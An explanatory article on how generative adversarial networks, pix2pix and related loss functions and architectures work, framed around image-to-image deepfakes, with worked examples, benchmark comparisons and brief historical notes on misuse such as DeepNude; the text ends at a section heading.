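# Generative adversarial networks, pix2pix and CycleGAN in image-to-image deepfakes

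## What an image-to-image deepfake is, and the parts it is built from

A deepfake is an image or video that a neural network has made or altered so that it passes for a real recording. To make an image-to-image deepfake, the software takes an existing photograph and returns a version in which part of the content has changed. For example, a neutral face may now smile, a street in July may have snow on it, or a warehouse may be missing from an aerial view. The rest of the scene stays roughly where it was.

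The word "deepfake" joins "deep learning", the branch of computing that trains large neural networks, with "fake". Researchers define it differently. Mirsky and Lee (2020), in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, define a deepfake as "believable media generated by a deep neural network". Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, also require the result to create a credible false impression about who did what, when or where. A summer photograph that software has turned into a convincing winter one can meet either definition, since it gives a false impression of when it was taken. A photograph that has only been cropped or colour-corrected would normally meet neither.

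### Three ways to fake a picture

Some networks turn random noise, a list of random numbers, into a picture, often a portrait of a person who does not exist. Each new list produces a new picture without editing an existing photograph. Mirsky and Lee call this synthesis and list royalty-free stock footage and fake online personas among its uses.

*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of face swapping as moving the identity of a source face onto a target image while keeping the target's pose, expression, lighting and background.

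Once trained, an image translation system needs only one input picture, and it returns the same scene in another form. The name comes from an analogy with language in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the pix2pix system. Just as an idea can be expressed in English or French, a scene can be shown as a colour photograph, a drawing of its edges or a map of labelled regions. The input and output share an underlying structure, so layout and pose carry over while surface appearance changes. CycleGAN, introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017), turned horses into zebras and summer views of Yosemite into winter ones.

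Face swapping borrows considerably from image translation. Li and colleagues class one line of face-swapping methods as image translation. In these methods, the software marks out the face region in the source and target pictures, generates a face with the source's identity and the target's pose, and blends that face into the target's background.

Surveys that deal only with faces usually count four kinds of deepfake: face swapping, synthesis of entire faces, attribute editing, and reenactment. Attribute editing, which changes features such as age or hair, is image translation with a face as the input. Reenactment, in which one person's movements drive another person's face, fits that description less closely because it keeps the face's identity and changes its pose or expression.

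Image translation software becomes a deepfake tool when its output looks like a photograph and someone presents it as one. Many uses of the software are not deceptive. For example, the CycleGAN software that puts stripes on a horse can also repaint a photograph in the style of Monet, and viewers would not mistake the resulting painting for a photograph.

### Convolutional networks and encoder-decoders

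A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph 256 pixels wide and 256 high holds 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 of them, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. An image translator turns one such grid into another.

A neural network does this with a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. If every number in the output had its own weight for every number in the input, a single layer that turned a 256-by-256-pixel colour photograph into another of the same size would need about 39 billion weights.

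A convolutional network needs far fewer weights than a fully connected one. It slides a filter, a small grid of weights covering perhaps 3 by 3 pixels, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right gives a large number wherever a dark area lies just to the left of a light one, anywhere in the picture. The numbers from all the positions form a new grid, called a feature map. A 3-by-3 filter over three colour channels has only 27 weights, and the network reuses them at every position. Each layer contains many filters, and later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so the network can combine edges into corners and textures, and those into eyes or windows.

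Many image translators arrange their convolutional layers as an encoder-decoder. The encoder shrinks the grid in steps, for example from 256 pixels a side to 128, then 64, and so on. The decoder then enlarges the grid back to full size, which is called upsampling. The bottleneck between them is too small to hold a copy of every pixel, so the encoder must summarise the image. If the training target is the input image, the network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. A translator can have the same structure but a different target. For example, it can turn an edge drawing of a shoe into a photograph of the shoe.

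### Loss functions and gradient descent

Before training, the network's weights are random and its output is meaningless. To train it, the developer chooses a loss function, a formula that scores the output with a single number, lower for better results. In the simplest case, the formula compares the output with a known correct picture.

Training then repeats a short cycle for each example. The network processes the example, and the loss function scores the output. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Over many thousands of steps, the loss falls and the pictures improve, at least as measured by the loss function.

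That last condition causes most of the problems described below. A network minimises exactly the quantity its designers specified, which may differ from what they wanted. Isola and colleagues compare this to the story of King Midas.

The two most familiar formulas for comparing pictures are the L1 and L2 distances. If y is the correct value of a pixel and ŷ is the network's value, the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences |y − ŷ| over all pixels. The L2 loss is the sum of the squares, (y − ŷ)². Strictly, the L2 or Euclidean distance is the square root of that sum, but training normally uses the squared version, as does the example below. Squaring gives large errors more weight relative to small ones. One pixel that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the L2 loss, while five pixels that are each off by 0.1 add only 0.05 in total. Under L1, both cases add 0.5.

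Both formulas compare each pixel with the pixel at the same position in the correct picture, so they need paired data, meaning training examples in which every input comes with its correct output. Mirsky and Lee point out that L1 and L2 also perform poorly when the two images have large offsets, such as different head poses. For example, a perfect portrait shifted slightly to the left can score worse than a blurry one in the right position.

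### Why pixel-by-pixel training gives blur

Perfect alignment does not solve a deeper problem, which is that most translation tasks have more than one right answer. For example, an edge drawing of a shoe does not show the colour of the leather, and a street map does not show where the trees are.

Among all real photographs that fit a given input, a pixel in a black-and-white picture might be black (0) with probability 0.6 and white (1) with probability 0.4. The network has to output one value, v, for that pixel. Its average L2 loss is 0.6v² + 0.4(1 − v)², which is lowest at v = 0.4, the mean. Its average L1 loss is 0.6v + 0.4(1 − v), or 0.4 + 0.2v, which is lowest at v = 0, the median.

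| Network's output | Average L2 loss | Average L1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 (grey) | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 1 (white) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

So L2 training favours a grey that occurs in none of the real photographs. L1 training always gives black, although four in ten of the photographs have white there.

Across a whole picture, the same arithmetic removes fine detail. Suppose a dark hair on pale skin could lie, with equal probability, in any of ten neighbouring columns of pixels, so that each column is dark with probability 0.1. L2 training spreads the hair into a faint smear ten columns wide, while L1 training leaves it out because the median of every column is skin. Pores, grass, brickwork and foliage lose detail in similar ways, and without these textures an image looks less like a photograph.

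Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, make this two-value argument about predicting the next frame of a video from earlier ones. They trace the L2 loss to the assumption that the data follow a bell curve with one peak, which fails when several outcomes are plausible. They scored predictions on 378 test videos by closeness to the true next frame, counting only the areas in motion, on a decibel scale where higher is better. The L2 network scored 27.6, lower than the 28.6 for repeating the previous frame unchanged, and the L1 network scored 28.7.

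L1 training weakens colour as well as detail. When several colours are plausible, the network learns to produce their median, which tends to be greyish. Isola and colleagues measured the colours in street scenes from a network trained with L1 alone and found a narrower range than in real photographs. One bus came out grey with L1 alone and red when they added an adversarial loss.

The problem also occurs beyond video frames and street scenes. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, finds the same pull towards the mean in variational autoencoders, a type of autoencoder that can also generate new images, because their standard training objective contains a squared error. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (2020) still listed regression to the mean as an open issue five years after Mathieu and colleagues described it.

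Training needs a loss that is low for black and for white but high for the grey in between. Nobody has a good way to write such a formula by hand for every texture. A generative adversarial network (GAN) replaces the handwritten formula with a second network, the discriminator, which trains alongside the image-producing network, the generator, and learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The adversarial loss is the part of the objective that rewards the generator for fooling the discriminator. Mathieu and colleagues explain the reasoning for a video with two equally likely futures. The discriminator can easily detect the average of the two, because that average never occurs in real footage, so the generator can fool it only by predicting one of the two real possibilities.

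In the video test, a network trained with both L2 and adversarial losses scored 30.6, against 27.6 for L2 alone. The comparison is a little uneven because the adversarial network also had extra training on larger patches of video. But similar extra training raised the score of another of the tested models by only 0.5, so the extra training probably accounts for a small part of the gain.

Isola and colleagues showed participants a real aerial photograph and a fake one that a network had made from a map, each for one second, and asked which was fake. The blurred fakes from the L1 network fooled them in 0.8% of trials. Adding the adversarial loss raised this to 18.9%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the pix2pix photographs of 2016 were still far from undetectable.

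Adversarial training improved sharpness more than variety. The same researchers report that their generator's output varied only slightly for a given input, even with some randomness built in. In the single-pixel example, this is like learning to avoid grey but not to produce black and white in the right proportions.

### The main works in order

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the GAN in 2014. Pix2pix followed in 2016 and learned translations from paired data. CycleGAN, in 2017, learned them from unpaired data, meaning two separate collections of pictures with no matching between individual images. Late in 2017, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, a Reddit user named "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces. In the 2020s image editing moved to diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in steps. *Instruction-based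 Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the move to the limits of GAN editors, which often worked only in narrow domains and made mostly coarse changes, while diffusion models offered finer control and could follow text. *Is This Edit Correct?* (2026) describes diffusion models as dominant in high-fidelity editing, although some newer systems combine them with autoregressive models, which build an image one piece at a time.

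Not all deepfakes are made with GANs, though people often assume they are. The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023) notes that deepfakes are usually described as forgeries made with machine learning, "especially" GANs. Li and colleagues recount that the original face-swap software was an autoencoder, and that a later program added an adversarial loss. Most current image editing uses diffusion models, which are a separate family from both GANs and autoencoders.

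## How a discriminator teaches a generator to make realistic images

In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each improving in response to the other. Their generator turned random noise into small pictures, such as handwritten digits and faces. Pix2pix later added an input photograph but still trained the two networks in alternation.

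### One training step

A training step starts with a small batch of real photographs and the same number of generated images. For each image, the discriminator outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real.

The discriminator's weights change first. Its loss for a real image x is −log D(x), where D(x) is its output and log is the natural logarithm. For a generated image, the loss is −log(1 − D(x)). An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 if the image is real and 2.303 if it is generated. Backpropagation and gradient descent lower this loss while the generator's weights stay fixed.

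Then the generator makes a new batch, and the discriminator scores it with its own weights fixed. Backpropagation runs from the score back through the discriminator to the pixels, calculating whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would raise the score. It continues into the generator, and gradient descent changes the generator's weights to produce pixels that score higher. For example, if the discriminator has learned to associate real skin with fine grain, the gradient on a smooth cheek will favour small variations in brightness. The generator receives no real photographs in this procedure, so all its information about them comes through the discriminator's gradient.

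Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once for each generator update because this required the least computation. Training the discriminator to its optimum after every generator update would take too much computation and would cause it to overfit a limited collection of photographs.

### The objective and the best possible discriminator

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the whole contest as one formula:

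min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average, E, is over real images x, and the second is over random inputs z, which the generator G turns into images G(z). The discriminator's updates raise V towards its upper limit of 0, and the generator's updates lower it.

To find the best discriminator for a given generator, let p_data(x) be the probability of image x among real photographs and p_g(x) its probability among generated ones. The image then contributes

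p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

to V. A discriminator with no limits on its capacity can set its output separately for every image, so each contribution can be maximised by itself. An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) has the slope a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero at y = a/(a + b). Hence the optimal discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

If a picture is three times as common among real photographs as among generated ones, D* gives it 0.75.

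Putting D* back into V shows what the generator minimises. Let m be the average of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. Then D* equals p_data/(2m), and log D* equals log(p_data/m) − log 2. The generated images give a matching term, log(p_g/m) − log 2. The two −log 2 terms add up to −log 4. The rest is a pair of Kullback–Leibler divergences, where KL(p‖m) is the average of log(p/m) over images drawn from p. Half the sum of the pair is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), so

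V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_g).

The JSD is 0 when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2 (about 0.693), when they have no images in common. The generator's best possible result is therefore V = −log 4 (about −1.386), which it reaches only by reproducing the distribution of real images exactly. D* is then 1/2 for every image.

### A two-outcome example

Suppose half of the real photographs of a certain shoe show it in black and half show it in brown. A generator makes flawless pictures of the shoe, but 90% of them show it in black.

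| | Black | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real images | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of generated images | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average of the two, m | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Optimal discriminator, D* | 0.357 | 0.833 |

For the real images, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from m is 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3), or 0.087. For the generated images, it is 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3), or 0.116. The JSD is the average of the two, about 0.102 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

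The same table gives the accuracy of the best possible detector. If real and fake images arrive in equal numbers, it should call every black shoe fake and every brown shoe real. It then correctly classifies 90% of the fakes and 50% of the real photographs, or 70% of all the images. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) relates this limit to the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The lowest possible error rate is one half minus half that distance. Here the distance is 0.4, so the lowest error rate is 0.3.

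If the generator made black and brown shoes equally often, the distance would be 0 and no detector, however powerful, could beat chance from the image alone. Other evidence, such as the original photograph or a witness, could still expose the fake. If a detector classifies 99% of new images correctly, the total variation distance is at least 0.98, so the generator's training stopped far short of its goal. A detector's failure to beat chance is much weaker evidence that the distance is small, since a better detector might succeed.

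A detectable difference also does not have to be a visible flaw. Every picture of a black shoe in the example is perfect, and the only evidence that it was generated is that the generator makes too many black shoes.

### Why training falls short

Real generators have usually been much further from their target than the one in the example. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Arjovsky and Bottou froze a generator and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against a generator that had already trained for 25 passes through the data and was making remarkably good pictures.

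Nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static. Real photographs occupy a thin surface within the enormous space of possible images, and the generator's images occupy another. Unless the two surfaces match over a large area, some boundary separates real images from generated ones almost perfectly.

The generator's gradients can vanish when the discriminator easily spots its fakes. If the sets of real and generated images do not overlap, the JSD is log 2 whether the fakes are nearly right or hopeless, so it gives the generator no direction for improvement. The original loss, log(1 − D), has a similar problem. Let C be the discriminator's raw score before a sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 to give D. The slope of the loss with respect to C is −D. If the discriminator gives a fake a score of 0.01, the slope is only −0.01, so the generator receives a weak signal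 for an image that badly needs to change.

Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise log D instead of minimising log(1 − D). The slope is now 1 − D, or 0.99 for the same fake. This is the non-saturating loss, and it has the same ideal endpoint. According to the survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), it eases the vanishing gradients but makes training more unstable and prone to oscillation.

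**Mode collapse.** A generator can also raise its score by repeating a few convincing images. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that it can occur when the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator. In the shoe example, the generator might make only black shoes. Each one passes on its own, and the standard loss has no separate term for variety. The discriminator can respond by giving all black shoes lower scores, but the generator may then switch to only brown ones.

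**Oscillation.** Even a very simple GAN can circle the solution forever. Suppose all the real data sit at position 0 on a line, the generator puts all its output at position θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through 0 with slope ψ. If the fakes are to the right of 0, the discriminator tilts to give higher scores on the left, and the generator moves left. But the discriminator is still tilted when the fakes reach 0, so they overshoot, and the same thing happens in the other direction. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the updates are infinitely small, θ² + ψ² stays constant in this example, so the pair never gets closer to the solution, θ = ψ = 0.

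The proof that the generator recovers the real distribution assumes networks of unlimited capacity, an optimal discriminator at every step, and direct updates to the probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that in practice gradient descent adjusts the weights of a finite network, which can represent only some distributions and can get stuck. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes arguments that a mixture of generators covering only a small set of images can fool a discriminator of limited size. Training can then appear to have succeeded even though the generated images lack much of the variety of the real ones.

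The discriminator used to train a generator is weaker than detectors built later. During training, it gets perhaps one update before the generator changes again. A detector built afterwards can train on as many of the generator's images as needed, and the generator no longer changes. The new discriminator in Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment had these advantages. Developers also weaken the training discriminator on purpose, because one that separates real from fake images perfectly gives the generator a poor gradient.

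### Repairs to the loss

Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaced the logarithms with squared errors. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) writes the two losses as

L_D = ½ E[(D(x) − b)²] + ½ E[(D(G(z)) − a)²]

L_G = ½ E[(D(G(z)) − c)²]

Here the discriminator is trained to give real images a score of b and fakes a score of a, while the generator is trained to produce fakes that score c. A common choice is a = 0 and b = c = 1. The discriminator's output no longer has to lie between 0 and 1, so the loss can penalise a score for being too high as well as too low. Under the non-saturating loss, a fake with a raw score of 3 produces a gradient with a strength of only 0.05, because the discriminator already classifies it as real. Under least squares with c = 1, the gradient has a strength of 2, which is the score's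 distance from the target. The generator therefore keeps moving fakes that have crossed the discriminator's boundary but still lie far from the real images.

Mao and colleagues found that the least-squares loss made training more stable and the pictures better, and CycleGAN later adopted it. They also proved that it minimises the Pearson χ² divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, but only when b − c = 1 and b − a = 2, conditions that the common choice of 0 and 1 does not meet. The practical advantage is uncertain. *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) cites a large comparison by Lucic and colleagues in which least squares and other new losses did not consistently improve on the original.

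Gradient penalties limit how steeply the discriminator's score can change as the pixels change, without altering the scoring rule. The Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty pushes this slope towards 1. Its discriminator estimates how far probability would have to move to turn the distribution of fakes into the distribution of real images. This distance shrinks as the fakes approach the real images, even when the two distributions do not overlap. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues limited the slope for a similar reason. They had derived a loss directly from the best detector's error rate, but the ideal discriminator for that loss can jump abruptly between 0 and 1, which gives the generator badly behaved gradients.

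A slope of 1 is still a problem at the end of training, because it keeps pushing a generator that has already reached the right distribution. A zero-centred penalty pushes the slope towards 0. The R1 version adds (γ/2) E[‖∇D(x)‖²] over real images to the discriminator's loss, where ∇D(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels and γ sets the penalty's strength. R2 does the same over generated images. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018), Mescheder and colleagues proved that such a penalty turns the endless circle in the one-point example into a spiral that ends at the solution, if training starts close enough and takes small enough steps. Shirvani lists adding noise to the training images as an alternative.

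A standard discriminator scores each image separately, so it can rate every image in a batch as probably real, even though half of them are always fake. Jolicoeur-Martineau's relativistic discriminator instead compares a real image x with a fake image G(z) and outputs sigmoid(C(x) − C(G(z))), the estimated probability that the real image is the more realistic of the two. If the raw scores C are 2 for the real image and 1 for the fake, a standard discriminator outputs 0.88 and 0.73, while the relativistic one outputs 0.73 for the pair. With the relativistic discriminator, the generator can lower its loss only by narrowing or reversing the gap between the two raw scores.

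Jolicoeur-Martineau reported more stable training and better images with relativistic GANs, including plausible 256-pixel pictures from only 2,011 training examples. Later results were mixed. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) generally found relativistic GANs less stable than Wasserstein GANs.

### R3GAN

In January 2025, Huang and colleagues combined the relativistic loss with both the R1 and R2 penalties in a system called R3GAN. The relativistic loss helps prevent mode collapse because it compares fakes with many individual real images, so pushing every fake just past one shared boundary is no longer enough. In the one-point example, training with the relativistic loss alone still circles, and the penalties stop the circling.

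Their convergence proof is local, meaning that it applies when both networks start close to a solution in which the generator reproduces the data exactly and the discriminator's score is flat around the real images. It also assumes small learning rates and a discriminator sensitive enough to detect any departure from the right distribution. Under those conditions, gradient descent converges to the solution at a steady rate. The proof does not show that training from random weights will ever get close enough to the solution for the proof to apply.

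An experiment by the same researchers shows how much that gap matters. They counted how many combinations each generator produced on Stacked MNIST, a set of images in which three handwritten digits form 1,000 possible combinations. The proof covers R1 alone, but training with R1 alone broke down early under both the standard and the relativistic loss. With both penalties, the generator produced 693 combinations under the standard loss and all 1,000 under the relativistic loss.

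Researchers usually compare image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID). They run large sets of real and generated images, often 50,000 generated ones, through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. It turns each image into a list of features. They then summarise each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features and calculate

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

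where r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower is better, and scores are comparable only on the same dataset and image size.

On 256-by-256-pixel images from FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, R3GAN had an FID of 2.75. StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator from 2020, scored 3.78, and the diffusion models in the comparison scored between 4.98 and 8.41. On 64-by-64-pixel images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, R3GAN scored 2.09. This was slightly better than the 2.23 of EDM, a diffusion model that needs 79 passes through its network to make an image, while R3GAN needs one. StyleGAN-XL scored better than both, at 1.52, but its discriminator uses a network already trained on ImageNet,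 which can lower FID without making the images look better to people.

The new loss directly accounts for little of the improvement. In shorter test runs on the faces, Huang and colleagues stripped StyleGAN2 of its special features, which raised FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and modern network layers then lowered it to 7.05. The researchers argue that the stable loss made those layers usable. R3GAN is unsuited to editing photographs as it stands, because the simplification removed StyleGAN's editing controls.

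### Results since R3GAN

Newer GANs have beaten R3GAN's ImageNet score. *UCD* (Xia, Xue and colleagues, 2025) stopped giving the discriminator the category label and trained it to work out the category itself. This lowered R3GAN's FID from 2.09 to 1.80, and a more heavily tuned version reached 1.47.

Other groups worked with 256-pixel ImageNet pictures, which Huang and colleagues had not tried. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) built GAT from transformers, the type of network behind language models, and trained it with an approximate version of R3GAN's loss. Enlarging the networks alone made training diverge, so they lowered the learning rate in proportion to the width. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the adversarial objective but also encouraged the generator to learn one fixed mapping from noise to images. The GAT group then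 introduced CAT in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026), which keeps the generator's coarse intermediate pictures consistent with the final one.

| System | Type | Image size | Network passes | FID on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3GAN | GAN | 64 | 1 | 2.09 |
| UCD, tuned | GAN | 64 | 1 | 1.47 |
| GAT | GAN | 256 | 1 | 2.18 |
| Adversarial flow, 112 layers | GAN–flow hybrid | 256 | 1 | 1.94 |
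| CAT | GAN | 256 | 1 | 1.56 |
| W-Flow | Flow | 256 | 1 | 1.29 |
| RAE+DiT | Diffusion | 256 | 500 | 1.13 |

The W-Flow score comes from *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), and the diffusion score comes from the CAT comparison. GANs are close to the best systems on this test but no longer lead it, even among one-step generators. Adversarial training is still used outside GANs too. For example, *ROAD* (2026) uses it to compress a slow diffusion model into a one-step generator.

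A GAN can achieve a low FID without its training reaching the theoretical endpoint. At that endpoint, a discriminator that takes both an image and a label should score a real photograph highest when the label is correct. Xia and colleagues tested this on their strengthened version of R3GAN and found that the discriminator ranked the correct label in its top ten, out of 1,000, only about 20% of the time. Their best version raised this to 55%.

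GAT and CAT generate a compressed code, which a separate, fixed decoder turns into pixels. The discriminator receives only the code, not the finished picture. This limitation matters for detection because the adversarial loss cannot correct any traces that the decoder adds.

FID can also miss obvious visual flaws. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), the model with the lowest FID in the main comparison produced skin images with a prominent grid pattern. Some researchers now combine several feature networks to miss fewer such flaws. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) uses fourteen, and real photographs score 1 on its scale. The best earlier ImageNet generator scored about 2.05, and the new system, iRDM, scored 1.30.

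## pix2pix: learning an edit from matched pairs

Pix2pix learns an edit from pairs of aligned pictures that show the input and the finished result, such as a street map and an aerial photograph of the same blocks, or a drawing of a shoe's edges and a photograph of that shoe. Researchers had usually designed a separate method for each such task. Isola and colleagues used the same objective and nearly the same networks for all of them, so a developer who wants a new edit mainly needs new training pairs. The developer of DeepNude, a 2019 app that made fake nude images of women, built it on pix2pix.

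### The objective

Pix2pix is a conditional GAN, meaning that both of its networks receive an input picture. The generator G turns the input x, and possibly some random noise z, into an output G(x, z). The discriminator D receives x together with either the correct photograph y or the generator's output. The adversarial part of the objective is

L_cGAN(G, D) = E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x, z)))].

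This differs from the original GAN formula only in the extra x, which lets the discriminator give a low score to a realistic photograph that does not match its input. Suppose the input map has a building on the left and the generator returns a flawless photograph with a tree there. A discriminator that received only the photograph would have no reason to give it a low score, but the conditional discriminator can, because it also receives the map. In the ideal case, its output for a pair is p(y|x) / (p(y|x) + p_G(y|x)), which compares how likely the photograph is for this input among real pairs and among generated ones.

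The second part of the objective is the L1 distance from the correct photograph, and the full problem is

G* = arg min_G max_D L_cGAN(G, D) + 100 · E[‖y − G(x, z)‖₁].

The weight of 100 makes the L1 term much larger than the adversarial term. The pix2pix tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, scales pixel values to between −1 and 1 and averages the L1 error over the picture. An average error of 0.1, or about 13 of the usual 255 brightness levels, then adds 10 to the generator's loss. The adversarial term adds only 0.69 when the discriminator scores a fake at 0.5.

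The adversarial term still matters because gradient descent depends on the slope of the loss, not its total value. Where the map shows a road, nearly every similar training example pulls those pixels towards grey, so L1 fixes the layout and the broad colours. But the map doesn't show where each leaf of a tree lies. Some examples pull a pixel there towards light green and others towards dark green, and near the median these pulls largely cancel. A weak adversarial gradient can then determine the result, pushing it towards sharp leaves rather than the blur that L1 alone would give.

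Isola and colleagues tested these separate roles by removing the L1 term. The pictures were much sharper than with L1 alone, but in some tasks they contained false details. Using both terms reduced these errors.

### Why each input gets one answer

Many photographs could match the same map, so a generator that used its random noise could return a different one each time. In early tests, Isola and colleagues fed noise into the generator along with the picture, but the generator learned to ignore it. They then switched to dropout, which sets a random half of the values in some layers to zero, and kept it on after training, but this produced only slight variation.

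The L1 term discourages variety. In the earlier example, a pixel is black in 60% of the matching photographs and white in 40%. A generator that always returns black has an average L1 loss of 0.40. One that uses its noise to return black 60% of the time and white 40% of the time reproduces the real proportions, but its output differs from the correct photograph in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of cases, so its loss is 0.48. pix2pix multiplies this 0.08 difference by 100. No use of noise can give a lower average L1 loss than always returning the median, which here is black.

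The adversarial term does little to offset this. The training set usually has only one photograph for each map, so the discriminator never receives a second valid photograph of the same place. It also scores each pair separately, so it doesn't penalize a generator for always producing the same convincing photograph for a given map.

### The U-Net generator

Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox designed the U-Net, an encoder-decoder with extra connections, in 2015 to mark out structures in biomedical images. In TensorFlow's version, the encoder has eight layers that shrink the grid from 256 pixels a side to 1. Each layer applies 4-by-4 filters at every second pixel, which halves the grid's width and height. The encoder reduces the 196,608 numbers in the input image to 512.

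A summary that small can record that the picture shows a four-storey brick building, but not the exact position of every window edge. A translator needs those positions because the edges in the output should lie where they do in the input.

Skip connections carry them from the encoder to the decoder. After the decoder has enlarged its grid to 2 by 2, the network attaches the encoder's 2-by-2 feature maps to it, and the next decoder layer works on both. The same happens at every size up to 128 by 128, where the encoder passes on 64 feature maps. These hold just over a million numbers, more than the original photograph contains. Hesse (2017), in *Image-to-Image Translation in Tensorflow*, says the connections let the network bypass the encoder-decoder part where that part isn't useful.

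Isola and colleagues compared generators with and without skip connections on the task of making street scenes from label maps, pictures in which each colour stands for a class of object such as "road" or "car". They measured how accurately a separate network could recognise those classes in the generated scenes. With the full objective, the U-Net scored 0.55 and the plain encoder-decoder 0.29. With L1 alone, the scores were 0.48 and 0.35, so the skip connections help even without a discriminator.

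Removing the skip connections had an even larger effect in a small replication by Kumar, Satyadharma and Singh (2025), *Paired and Unpaired Image to Image Translation using Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained the U-Net on street scenes and measured an FID of 100.5 with skip connections and 340.1 without them. They used only 256 generated images per test, far fewer than usual, so these scores are not comparable with those of other papers. They also report the same score, 275.91, for two other datasets without skip connections, and one of those is probably a copying error.

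### The PatchGAN discriminator

The L1 term handles the broad layout, so Isola and colleagues limited the discriminator to local detail. Their PatchGAN scores small overlapping patches, and the loss averages the scores.

It has five convolutional layers, all with 4-by-4 filters. In the first three, the filter moves two pixels at a time, and in the last two it moves one. Machine Learning Mastery's *How to Implement Pix2Pix GAN Models From Scratch With Keras* works out how much of the picture affects each score by going backwards from a single number in the output. At each layer,

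new width = (old width − 1) × step + 4.

| Layer | Step | Width that affects one score | Layer's output for a 256-pixel picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (last) | 1 | 4 | 30 × 30 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 31 × 31 |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | 32 × 32 |
| 2 | 2 | 34 | 64 × 64 |
| 1 (first) | 2 | 70 | 128 × 128 |

For example, the third layer's width is (7 − 1) × 2 + 4 = 16. The discriminator produces 900 scores, each for a 70 × 70 pixel patch. The three steps of two multiply to eight, so neighbouring patches lie eight pixels apart and overlap by 62. A pixel near the centre belongs to at least 64 patches. The outermost patches extend 23 pixels past the edge of the picture, where the software fills in zeros.

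The discriminator applies the same filters across the whole picture, so it is small and can score pictures of any size. With TensorFlow's layer sizes, it has about 2.8 million weights, compared with 54 million in the generator.

The patch discriminator cannot check whether distant parts of a picture agree. In a portrait 256 pixels wide, the eyes may be 100 pixels apart, so no patch contains both. Suppose that half of the people in the training photographs have brown eyes and half have blue, and that a generator picks the colour of each eye at random. Half of its portraits have mismatched eyes, but each eye looks real, and the two colours occur equally often, as in the photographs. The discriminator's average score over patches is therefore the same for this generator as for one that always matches the eyes. Similar errors include mismatched earrings, shadows that fall in different directions,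 and a roofline that passes behind a tree and comes out at another height.

The discriminator can prevent some of these errors because it receives each patch of the output with the matching patch of the input. If the input is a photograph with two brown eyes, the discriminator can check each eye against it. The risk is greatest when the generator has to invent a property such as eye colour, as it does when colouring a line drawing. The generator can still match the eyes in that case, because the U-Net's bottleneck combines information from the whole picture, but the adversarial loss does not penalise a mismatch.

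### The Cityscapes experiments

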